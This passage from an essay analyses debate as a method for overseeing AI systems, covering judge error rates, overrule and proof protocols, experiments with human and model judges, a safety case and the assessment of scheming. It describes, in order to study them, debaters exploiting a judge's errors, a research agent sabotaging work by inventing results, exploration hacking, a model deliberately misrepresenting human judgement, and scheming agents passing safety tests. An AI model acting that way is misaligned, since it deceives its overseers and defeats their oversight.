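Bob doesn't need complete freedom to do this. If he could choose from only 50 random leaf questions, he would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that the judge gets wrong (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With 300, his chance would be 95 per cent. He doesn't have to understand the judge's weaknesses either, because training rewards him whenever he happens to find one.

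Real errors may be easier to find than these scattered ones, because judges tend to err in the same direction. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, approvals of wrong answers made up at least 70 per cent of the judges' errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and debate format. A dishonest proposer has an advantage with such a judge on almost every question.

Debaters can also seek out errors in external checks, such as the passport office's out-of-date page. But if Bob can't edit the pages, he can only use errors that already exist. A person's answer, however, may change with the wording, the order of the arguments or the debater's tone, so a skilled debater can create new errors as well as find old ones. An outdated page is also easier to correct than a widespread belief, and every later debate benefits from the correction.

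### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Irving's 2025 post proposes a way to live with errors when nobody knows where they are. It assumes only that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her, with one extra power. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions. If R(x) = 1 and the debate asks the judge question x, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. The limit on this power is

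probability that R(x) = 1, for x drawn from μ ≤ ε

where μ is some agreed distribution of questions.

In the illustration, ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can mark 100 of the 10,000 questions if they are all equally likely under μ. If Alice's false claim depends on the judge's mistakes, an honest Bob marks exactly those 100 and corrects them. Irving shows that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that would survive errors in any fraction ε of the answers.

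This protects against false claims but also makes true ones harder to defend. Bob's claim about the passport depended on three answers. Even if all three were right and the claim were true, an opponent who can change 100 answers could change one of them and win. Bob would need so much separate support for his claim that 100 changes could not remove it all, and few everyday facts have that much support.

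Bob's rule would also be far too long to write down, because it has to accept or reject every possible question. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a particular question, and the operators reset him after each reply so that he can't adapt. They also ask him about a random sample of questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff works like the frozen copies used in cross-examination, but he would have to work out a great deal in advance.

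Choosing μ is the harder problem. It could be the natural distribution of questions people ordinarily face. But trained debaters may steer almost every dispute towards rare, strange questions. Those could all fall within the 1 per cent that people get wrong, so a judge who is 99 per cent accurate in ordinary life might be wrong about nearly everything the debaters ask.

Alternatively, μ could be the distribution of questions that trained debaters raise. Developers can observe this distribution by running debates, but they would then have to assume that people are 99 per cent accurate on those strange questions, which is much harder to believe. The distribution would also shift whenever the debaters changed their strategy.

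### Can anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, raised two objections in the comments. The first is that no experiment can verify ε, because many of the questions developers want people to answer have no known correct answers to check their answers against.

Irving replied that on some questions people can get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as giving a team of experts more time. If developers also knew μ, they could compare ordinary answers with these better ones to get a partial estimate of ε. Failing that, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second method "isn't amazing".

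The second method finds the largest safety margin that is practical for developers, which may be smaller than the one they need. The first is more informative, but it misses any mistake that the experts share with everyone else. External checks have an advantage here because an error rate can be measured for part of O, though not for M. For example, a laboratory can test a thermometer against a reference instrument, and an auditor can call the passport office to check a sample of its web pages.

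Dai's other objection is that in a large domain, Bob can overwrite every oracle answer that would help Alice. Suppose an oracle can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and μ gives all programs equal weight. Alice wants to show that one particular program stops. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob can overwrite them all, and Alice can win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai noted that this assumes Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff.

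The same thing could happen with passports. If μ covers everything people ask about, passport questions make up far less than 1 per cent of it, so Bob can overwrite every answer about passports. If μ covers only passport questions, he can't, but then somebody has to decide which questions count as being about passports, and that decision is another part of M.

### Proofs that tolerate wrong answers

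The protocols that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026 also rely on conclusions that can survive some wrong answers, but they have no second debater. One of them works like this:

1. Alice carries out M and records every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. She can't change an entry later without the judge noticing.
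3. She gives a cryptographic proof that M, run on the recorded answers, reaches her conclusion.
4. The judge picks entries at random, asks the oracle those questions, and accepts if all the answers match.

Since the judge picks the entries after Alice has committed to them, nobody can steer the check towards a weak spot. If more than a fraction ε of her answers differ from the oracle's, 2/ε random checks will miss every difference at most 13.5 per cent of the time. For ε = 1 per cent, that means 200 checks, and about 460 would reduce the chance of missing every difference to 1 per cent.

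These checks compare Alice's answers with the oracle's, so they can't detect the oracle's mistakes. M's conclusion has to tolerate those mistakes. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 questions, suppose the conclusion would hold even if any 200 answers were wrong, and the judge gets 100 wrong. Alice would have to falsify more than 100 other answers to reverse the conclusion, and random checks would probably catch her. If the conclusion could tolerate only 50 wrong answers, the judge's mistakes might reverse it even if Alice reported every answer faithfully.

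Chen and colleagues consider it natural to assume this tolerance when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn wouldn't mean much. They suggest creating tolerance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This guards against slips and misreadings but, like any majority vote, does little against systematic errors.

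Some conclusions, like the one about the cold store, can be made wrong by a single error. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that, for this reason, no single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle.

The judge in these protocols must also start with a description of M. Alice proves that she followed it, but not that it was a sensible way to answer the question. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about tasks that people don't know how to perform and so can't describe, which are among the tasks for which developers most want debate.

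### What people do with evidence they can check

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people had access to real sources and chose M for themselves. The researchers gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. They then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final probability for each answer.

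GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants were right on 74 per cent, so on average they would have done no worse by agreeing with GPT-4 every time. Half of them also had a list of research suggestions written by GPT-4, and that half scored 73 per cent, which was not significantly different.

Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the research had some value. But many treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One participant who had settled on a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

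The sources may not have been at fault here. Participants decided which pages to look for, what those pages implied and when they had read enough, and those decisions belong to M. The research suggestions should have helped participants decide which pages to look for, but on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged only 39 per cent of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

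There was no opponent, who would be expected to supply the contradicting page. Recchia and colleagues had tried something closer to debate in a preliminary experiment, where 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 and some of them also read one argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments scored 73 per cent, those who didn't scored 69 per cent, and GPT-3.5 alone scored 75 per cent. Both experiments used old models and people without expertise, so they are weak evidence about a full debate between current systems.

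### Beliefs that the judge brings to the debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tested multi-round debates against judges' existing beliefs. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the claims concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed.

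A judge's existing beliefs affect how they interpret genuine evidence. One of the claims was about whether a crash in 2000 happened on a commercial flight or a test flight. A report confirming that a supersonic aircraft crashed that year would pass any external check. Someone who believed that supersonic airliners never carried passengers could accept the report and conclude that the flight must have been a test.

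| Human judges | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Several judges, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate corrected some false beliefs, while consultancy did not. But individual judges finished only about 8 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The debate group also happened to start below 50 per cent, which left it more room to rise by luck. Voting gave the best result, but the design favoured it because the researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers of people with opposite beliefs, so their errors could partly cancel out.

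Debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The researchers also told some judges to hold a true or a false general belief. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the false one. It seems to have used arguments from both sides to support whichever belief it had been given. An instructed belief may be harder to change than a real one, because a model that keeps to it is also following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro held to the false belief less firmly, and its accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

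None of these debates ended in an external check. A check could have settled whether the aircraft in the accident carried paying passengers, if the debaters had narrowed the dispute to that question and the judge had accepted that the answer mattered.

### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one that Buhl and colleagues sketch concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a sealed data centre. It might work for twelve hours, send back something like a research paper, and start afresh. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. The argument has four main claims:

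1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers at no more than a small, known rate.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The system can't do unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The second claim is the one that depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues have to assume that the human input is good and that the AI model which imitates people in most debates adds few systematic errors of its own. They suggest testing people in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. But people who judge mathematics well may judge research plans badly, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. The imitating model might even misrepresent human judgement on purpose.

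M could also miss things that are true. An experienced researcher may know that a project will fail because it resembles many that did, but be unable to break this knowledge into steps a judge could check. Better answers to the leaf questions would not help, because there is no argument for them to complete.

Under the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues deal with steering by treating each remaining error as if the system had placed it where it would do most harm, because they don't expect the errors to be random. They then limit the system to work in which serious sabotage would take many bad actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, developers should expect about one bad action. That may be acceptable if sabotage would take twenty, but clearly not if one is enough.

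The company would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed them all. This catches flaws that judges notice some of the time, but not flaws they never notice.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. They suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, much as Bob does in Irving's protocol.

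### Does training reach the equilibrium?

M(O) describes the result of ideal play, so it predicts a trained system's behavior only if training comes close to ideal play. To check this, Buhl and colleagues would look for signs such as rewards that have stopped rising. But rewards could also stop rising because of exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids trying a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For instance, Bob might never mention a certain kind of flaw. Developers would need evidence that there are no much better strategies left for the debaters to try, and nobody yet knows how to get that evidence reliably.

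Even this evidence would be useless with a bad judge, because debaters who explore every strategy will find whatever wins, true or not.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) examine the learning problem mathematically in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Most earlier theory assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from verdicts, one debate at a time, and never see the correct answers.

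In one example, Alice and Bob debate a single question with two possible answers, and Alice can support either answer with a decisive argument or a weak one. The decisive argument makes the judge rule for the truth whatever Bob replies, but with the weak one the verdict depends on his reply. Alice doesn't know which answer is right or which argument is decisive, so she picks a combination at random and keeps it until she loses. A quarter of the time she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob then replies in her favour, she wins every debate and keeps giving the wrong answer forever.

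Bob has no reason to reply that way if he gains from each win. But much of the theory scores a debater by its worst possible record. In the worst case Alice always has the decisive argument, so Bob loses whatever he says and all his strategies score the same. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the debates that Bob could have won. He then has to challenge her, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5, however many debates they hold.

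Better scoring doesn't always solve the problem. In another example, opposing debaters who use it can still get half the questions wrong, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But the cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and developers can't reward that goal directly without knowing the truth themselves. The example shows that competition can slow learning, but not how developers could safely do without it.

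Lechner and colleagues also study what happens when the judge sometimes gives a wrong verdict. For every d, they construct a learning problem where the best possible learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts cause any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k corrupted ones, the corruption leads to close to k mistakes when k is large. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts in 10,000 training debates could therefore lead to a thousand wrong answers, give or take a constant factor.

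The researchers designed these as worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do far less harm in real training. Still, the cases suggest that each wrong verdict does more harm than its share of the total implies. External checks would prevent the wrong verdicts that come from a judge's mistaken answers to leaf questions. But a verdict like the one about the two-week passport service would still count towards k, even though every check behind it was correct.

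## Questions that no external check settles

Debaters can narrow a dispute about passports to a question they can settle by checking a calendar or a website. They can narrow other disputes too, but never to a question that a program, a sensor or a document could settle. The reasons differ, and checks can help more with some of these disputes than with others.

### Why some questions resist

Suppose someone has promised to keep a friend's secret, but the law requires them to report it. Alice says they should keep the promise and Bob says they should obey the law. Alice and Bob may agree on what the promise was, what the law requires and what will happen in either case, and still disagree. Philosophers dispute whether there are moral facts that would make either of them right, but even those who believe in such facts have no way to measure those facts.

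Irving and colleagues admitted in 2018 that someone could easily trust debate on questions about cats and dogs but doubt it on complex moral questions, because people may not give up a mistaken moral feeling whatever the debaters say. They suggested choosing a subject where people's unaided answers tend to be biased and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias.

Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if something had been different. A programmer can often answer one about a program by changing the input and running it again, but nobody can rerun an illness. Suppose that in a large trial 60 per cent of patients recover with a drug and 40 per cent recover without it. One patient took the drug and recovered, and the debaters disagree about whether the drug made the difference. If everyone who would recover without the drug also recovers with it, the drug made the difference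 in 20 of every 60 recoveries among those who took it. But the trial would give the same result if the drug cured the 60 per cent who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevented the other 40 per cent from recovering, in which case it made the difference in all 60. So the chance that it made the difference for this patient could be anywhere from one in three to certainty, and a bigger trial wouldn't narrow the range.

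Some questions cannot be answered by measurement until their terms are defined. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Other researchers use the word only for a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A system that secretly steers customers towards one company's products without seeking power is scheming under the first definition but not the second. Two debaters could have a complete record of its actions and still disagree about whether it schemed.

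Other conclusions rest on many weak signs, so no single leaf question settles them. Whether a system is scheming is often one of these conclusions, even when everyone agrees on what "scheming" means.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. In their example, the assessment draws on ten papers, each with some evidence that the agent is safe. All ten may depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Their errors would then be correlated, so if one paper is misleading, the others probably are too.

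A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being a schemer. A safe agent passes the test in every paper, and a scheming one has a 50 per cent chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, an agent that passes all ten has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a schemer. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, and that a scheming agent would then pass every test. The chance that the agent is scheming rises to about 9 per cent, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely lower it.

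Repeating the experiments would not expose the problem, because every result is genuine. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols can't combine such evidence properly. Debate usually breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so that the claim follows if the steps are true. In a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities, and the final figure depends on how they are related. These relations can be hard to find, because a group of papers can be linked even if no two of them are. For example, tossing two coins produces three facts: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Learning one of these facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but any two determine the third.

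This criticism comes partly from supporters of debate. Three of the four people who wrote the paper, Irving, Buhl and Pfau, also wrote the safety case sketch with Hilton.

Bob, the opponent, can point out that all ten papers assume the same theory, and the judge can then trust them less. But Bob may not notice the assumption if he is a copy of the model that wrote the papers, and even if he does, the judge still has to decide how much less to trust them.

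Li and colleagues come closest to a formal answer. Their sampling protocol works even if the papers' errors are correlated, because its guarantee holds for any pattern of errors. But it needs a rule, such as a majority vote, under which enough correct papers make the claim true. No such rule exists for scheming, because an agent could be a schemer even if all ten papers correctly reported that it passed.

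In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives probabilities for combinations of sub-claims, so he could in principle express a correlation between them. But the leaf question tests his probability for a single sub-claim, so the judge learns little about whether he has the correlation right.

Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that weak evidence is hard to use in debate, where exposing one flaw is normally enough to win. They suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. This protects an honest case built from modest evidence, but it doesn't help with the ten papers, where the confidence in each one may be reasonable and the mistake comes from combining them.

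One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people will notice some bad AI-written papers and trust all AI-written papers less. Millions of them might then change opinions only as much as thousands of human-written ones, and the main harm would be slow progress rather than false confidence. This is plausible while people can still spot some of the bad papers, but people who distrust AI-written papers in general still won't know which ones share a weakness.

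Bowkis and colleagues point to methods from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also consider having an agent select a few key papers. This would simplify the dependencies, but people would then have to trust the agent's selection.

### Should a city ban cars from its centre?

Policy questions usually mix several kinds of difficulty. If Alice argues for a ban on cars in a city centre and Bob argues against it, they might divide the question like this:

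| Part of the question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Do taxis, delivery vans and disabled drivers' cars count? | A definition that someone has to choose |
| Is the air on the main shopping street over the legal limit? | A sensor |
| How many shoppers arrive by car? | A count |
| How much traffic would move to the ring road? | A forecast, which a month's trial closure could test |
| Would shops have less trade in ten years? | A forecast that resolves too late to reward the debaters |
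| Is cleaner air worth longer journeys? | A weighing of interests |

Even waiting ten years would not fully answer the question about trade. If takings fell by 5 per cent, the debaters could still disagree about whether takings would have fallen anyway because of online shopping.

Suppose every forecast is accurate, and the ban will prevent 30 hospital admissions a year while adding ten minutes to 5,000 journeys on each of 250 working days. The extra travel comes to about 208,000 hours a year, or 6,900 hours for each admission prevented. Measurement cannot settle whether that is a good exchange. Economists can estimate a rate from what people pay to save time or avoid illness, but rich people can pay more, so a council that uses this method has already taken a position on whose interests count. The totals also don't show whether the people who breathe the cleaner air are the ones who make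 the longer journeys.

Dividing the question has still shown Alice and Bob where they disagree. They may have first thought they disagreed about pollution, but they now know that they agree about it and disagree about the exchange.

### When the choice of parts decides the answer

Dividing a question into parts can do harm, because the person who chooses the parts can choose them to produce a particular answer.

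Suppose Alice proposes to decide on the ban by asking five yes-or-no questions and following the majority of the answers. She asks whether the air would be cleaner, the streets would be quieter, fewer people would die on the roads, more people would cycle, and shops would keep their trade. The first four answers are yes and the last is no, so the ban wins by four to one. Bob puts all the benefits into a single question, whether the centre would be more pleasant, and then asks whether shops, disabled drivers, delivery firms and commuters would each be spared extra costs. The first answer is yes and the other four are no, so the ban loses by four to one, although every answer on both lists is correct.

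A stability test would not detect the trick. Changing either result would require overturning two of the four winning answers, so ρ, the measure of sensitivity from prover-estimator debate, is only 2 for both lists. It is 4 in Li and colleagues' example with the published papers.

Their protocol does have a condition that rules out loaded lists. Write L(x) for the right answer to the original question x, and L(y₁) to L(y_q) for the right answers to its q parts. The agreed rule for combining answers, M_D, may accept a division only if

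M_D(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever each zᵢ = L(yᵢ)

In words, correct answers to the parts must give the correct answer to the whole. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this condition, and their rule allows a division to be rejected if it is too hard to verify. For the count of primes, addition guarantees the condition. But a judge can't tell which of the two lists about the car ban satisfies it without already having a view on the ban, and if there is no right answer about the ban, L(x) doesn't exist. The judge could reject both lists, but then the debate would produce no answer.

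Dividing a question into parts can also change the result even when nobody is trying to mislead. Suppose three judges agree that the ban is justified only if pollution is serious and the ban would reduce it.

| Judge | Is pollution serious? | Would the ban reduce it? | Is the ban justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

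A panel of judges can approve a ban if they vote on each part of the question, but reject it if they vote on the question as a whole. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. Developers who want several judges to vote have to decide which vote counts, and the judges' answers don't determine that.

Dividing an easy question into parts can also make it harder to answer, as in the obfuscated arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to prevent. A sensor can show whether the air on the shopping street is over the pollution limit. If Bob expects to lose on that question, he might insist on first working out how much of the pollution comes from each bus, boiler and lorry.

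Bowkis and colleagues set a more modest standard, under which dividing a question is useful as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. They consider it an open question how far this holds for AI safety research. For the car ban, the sensor and the traffic count meet this standard, but the trade-off between admissions and travel time probably does not, because it is no easier to judge by itself.

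### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

Nearly all debate experiments avoid these difficulties by using questions with an answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) deliberately used questions without one in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They point out that lying means saying something one believes to be false, whereas most experiments only assign a debater the wrong answer. A debater who believes that answer may defend it as well as an honest debater would.

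Researchers collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also opinion questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. To determine the positions of four models, they asked each one every question five times, then asked again in different words. They dropped any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145.

In some debates, the researchers let a model choose its side after reading a description of a judge who would disagree with its view. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might read that the judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, though they rarely abandoned their own view when they read no description of the judge.

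A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. The researchers told it to be objective, and it never played the character in the description. Each pair of models debated every question, and each debater had three turns. In some debates both sides wrote at the same time, and in others the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying.

All four models won more often when defending what they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as evidence for the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their other results suggest a different explanation. Across 24 verdicts on the same question in the simultaneous debates, the judge's verdicts agreed 84.5 per cent of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. If that figure is the share of verdicts for the more popular side, random verdicts would have given about 58 per cent. So the judge seems to have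 had firm opinions, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. Language models learn from similar data and probably share many opinions. If the judge usually shared the debaters' beliefs, the debaters would win more often when defending those beliefs, even if they argued no better.

The ratings of individual arguments fit this explanation. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments that the same debater had made for and against the debater's own belief, and tended to rate the ones against it as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments. But if the better-rated arguments lost more debates, the judge may have been voting for the conclusion it preferred.

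The researchers list the lack of human judges as a limitation and call their way of measuring beliefs relatively weak. The debaters were also not much more capable than the judge. Without an answer key, the researchers couldn't measure the judge's accuracy.

When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The right answer to a moral dilemma, if there is one, does not depend on who spoke last, so some of those verdicts must have been mistaken or arbitrary, even though no external check can settle the dilemmas.

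### Does philosophy need separate treatment?

Wei Dai argued in a discussion of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues that philosophy is a particular danger for debate. Debaters may ask people questions that nobody has considered before. People deal with unfamiliar questions by reasoning philosophically, but this is slow and may be hard for AI systems to learn. A judge without time for it could give a confused answer, or a debater could find an argument that works on the judge like a jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model ignore its rules.

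Marie Buhl, who posts as Marie_DB, replied that the safety case already tries to keep the questions asked during deployment similar to those in training, and to keep training the debaters throughout. Dai's worry also covered training itself, when debaters are already searching for whatever wins. Continued training can't fix that if the people whose judgements guide it are confused.

Dai added that philosophy is path-dependent, because people who accept a wrong idea are then hard to talk out of it. Philosophers who strongly disagree are also each confident of being right. Dai hopes people can still make progress if left alone, but doubts that the process could withstand AI systems pushing hard for particular conclusions.

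Irving was more optimistic and suggested that researchers could turn part of a philosophical problem into precise rules, then check those rules on questions that people judge well. Debates could then rely less on human opinion about strange questions. Dai answered that nobody can quickly become confident that such rules are right, and that several that looked good have turned out to be flawed. Dai's examples came from decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction.

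Irving thought a flawed theory could still be useful. Newton's physics is wrong at very high speeds, but engineers rely on it because they know where it has been tested. Debaters might likewise be able to show that a theory doesn't settle a question because it isn't reliable in that range. That is easier than finding a better theory. The AI systems might know the better theory but be unable to convince anyone of it, so people would get less out of them. Irving thought this acceptable unless the world is so competitive that only perfect answers are good enough.

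Dai objected that nobody can formally describe the range in which the philosophical theories are right. An AI system that answered every physics question with Newton's laws could be disastrous, especially if it had adversaries. I think Dai's argument is the stronger one in this exchange.

Engineers can list the speeds and sizes at which they have tested Newton's laws, but nobody has a similar list for theories of how to live or make decisions.

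Another participant questioned whether philosophy belongs in a category of its own. Some questions have a true answer that takes a great deal of work to find. Debate has trouble with these, but they also arise in technical subjects, probably sooner, so a good solution should work for any subject. Other questions, among which this participant included ethics and decision theory, have no true answer, and people have to deliberate about what they want. People could waste most of the future's value by deliberating badly, but better debate protocols would not prevent that.

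This distinction usefully separates the car ban's traffic forecast from the trade-off between admissions and travel time. It doesn't remove the need for philosophy, because whether ethics has true answers is a disputed philosophical question. Buhl and colleagues' safety case leaves out value judgements, but Dai's worry about unfamiliar questions still applies to it, because AI research can raise unfamiliar questions too.

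### Answers that stop short

Debaters don't have to answer every question. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob could defeat her by naming an advantage of Bali that she can't counter with an advantage of Alaska.

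An external check can sometimes test a claim of ignorance. Suppose the debaters disagree about who would win a board game, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says the game would go on too long to settle. They play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. Otherwise, Alice has justified her claim. No such check exists for the car ban, where the judge has to decide whether health and travel time are comparable.

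The reward for admitting ignorance is also hard to set. If it is too generous, debaters will win by arguing that nobody can know anything. Developers would notice this because the debates would become useless, but they might miss the opposite failure, in which Alice gives a confident answer to an unanswerable question and Bob can't convince the judge that she should have admitted ignorance.

Alice would help the council more by giving a conditional answer than by saying she doesn't know. She could say that, considering only these two effects, the ban is worthwhile if preventing one hospital admission is worth more than 6,900 hours of travel. The judge can check the arithmetic, while the council still makes the decision.

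Developers could also return only the parts of an answer that pass a check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes something similar for a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. Acceptance depends only on passed checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through, so the model gains nothing from being persuasive. However, such answers favour whatever is easy to measure. A report on the car ban would include the air readings and the journey times, but not what it means to a disabled resident to stop visiting a friend. The council could get the wrong impression even if every line were correct.

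Finally, developers could accept human judgement as the standard, since people are the source of any information about human values. This could involve more than a quick verdict. For example, people with different backgrounds could deliberate together and use AI systems to look for inconsistencies in their views. But if the right answer is whatever the judge believes after the debate, a debater who manipulates the judge into agreeing is right by definition. The standard therefore has to be separate from the verdict in any one debate. It might be the view a panel reaches over several weeks, after hearing both sides in both orders. Collecting such views is slow and expensive, and somebody has to choose the panel.

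### Testing debate without known answers

Debate has rarely been tested on questions that no external check can settle, because researchers have mostly chosen questions whose answers they could check. The stories, programs, mathematics problems and claims about COVID-19 in the main experiments all came with answer keys. Rahman and colleagues argued that test questions should be verifiable, but Carro and colleagues knowingly used some that were not.

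Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes. Researchers could give non-experts questions that are hard for them to judge but easy for experts, and use the experts' answers as the key. Or they could use research projects that finished after a model's training cutoff, so the outcome is known but the model has not seen it. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether AI agents can predict sets of correlated events, which would show directly whether the agents can combine evidence that isn't independent.

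These tests would cover the problem of the ten papers better than anything published so far. They would be less informative about the promise and the secret, because experts in ethics disagree and no later event will show which of them was right.
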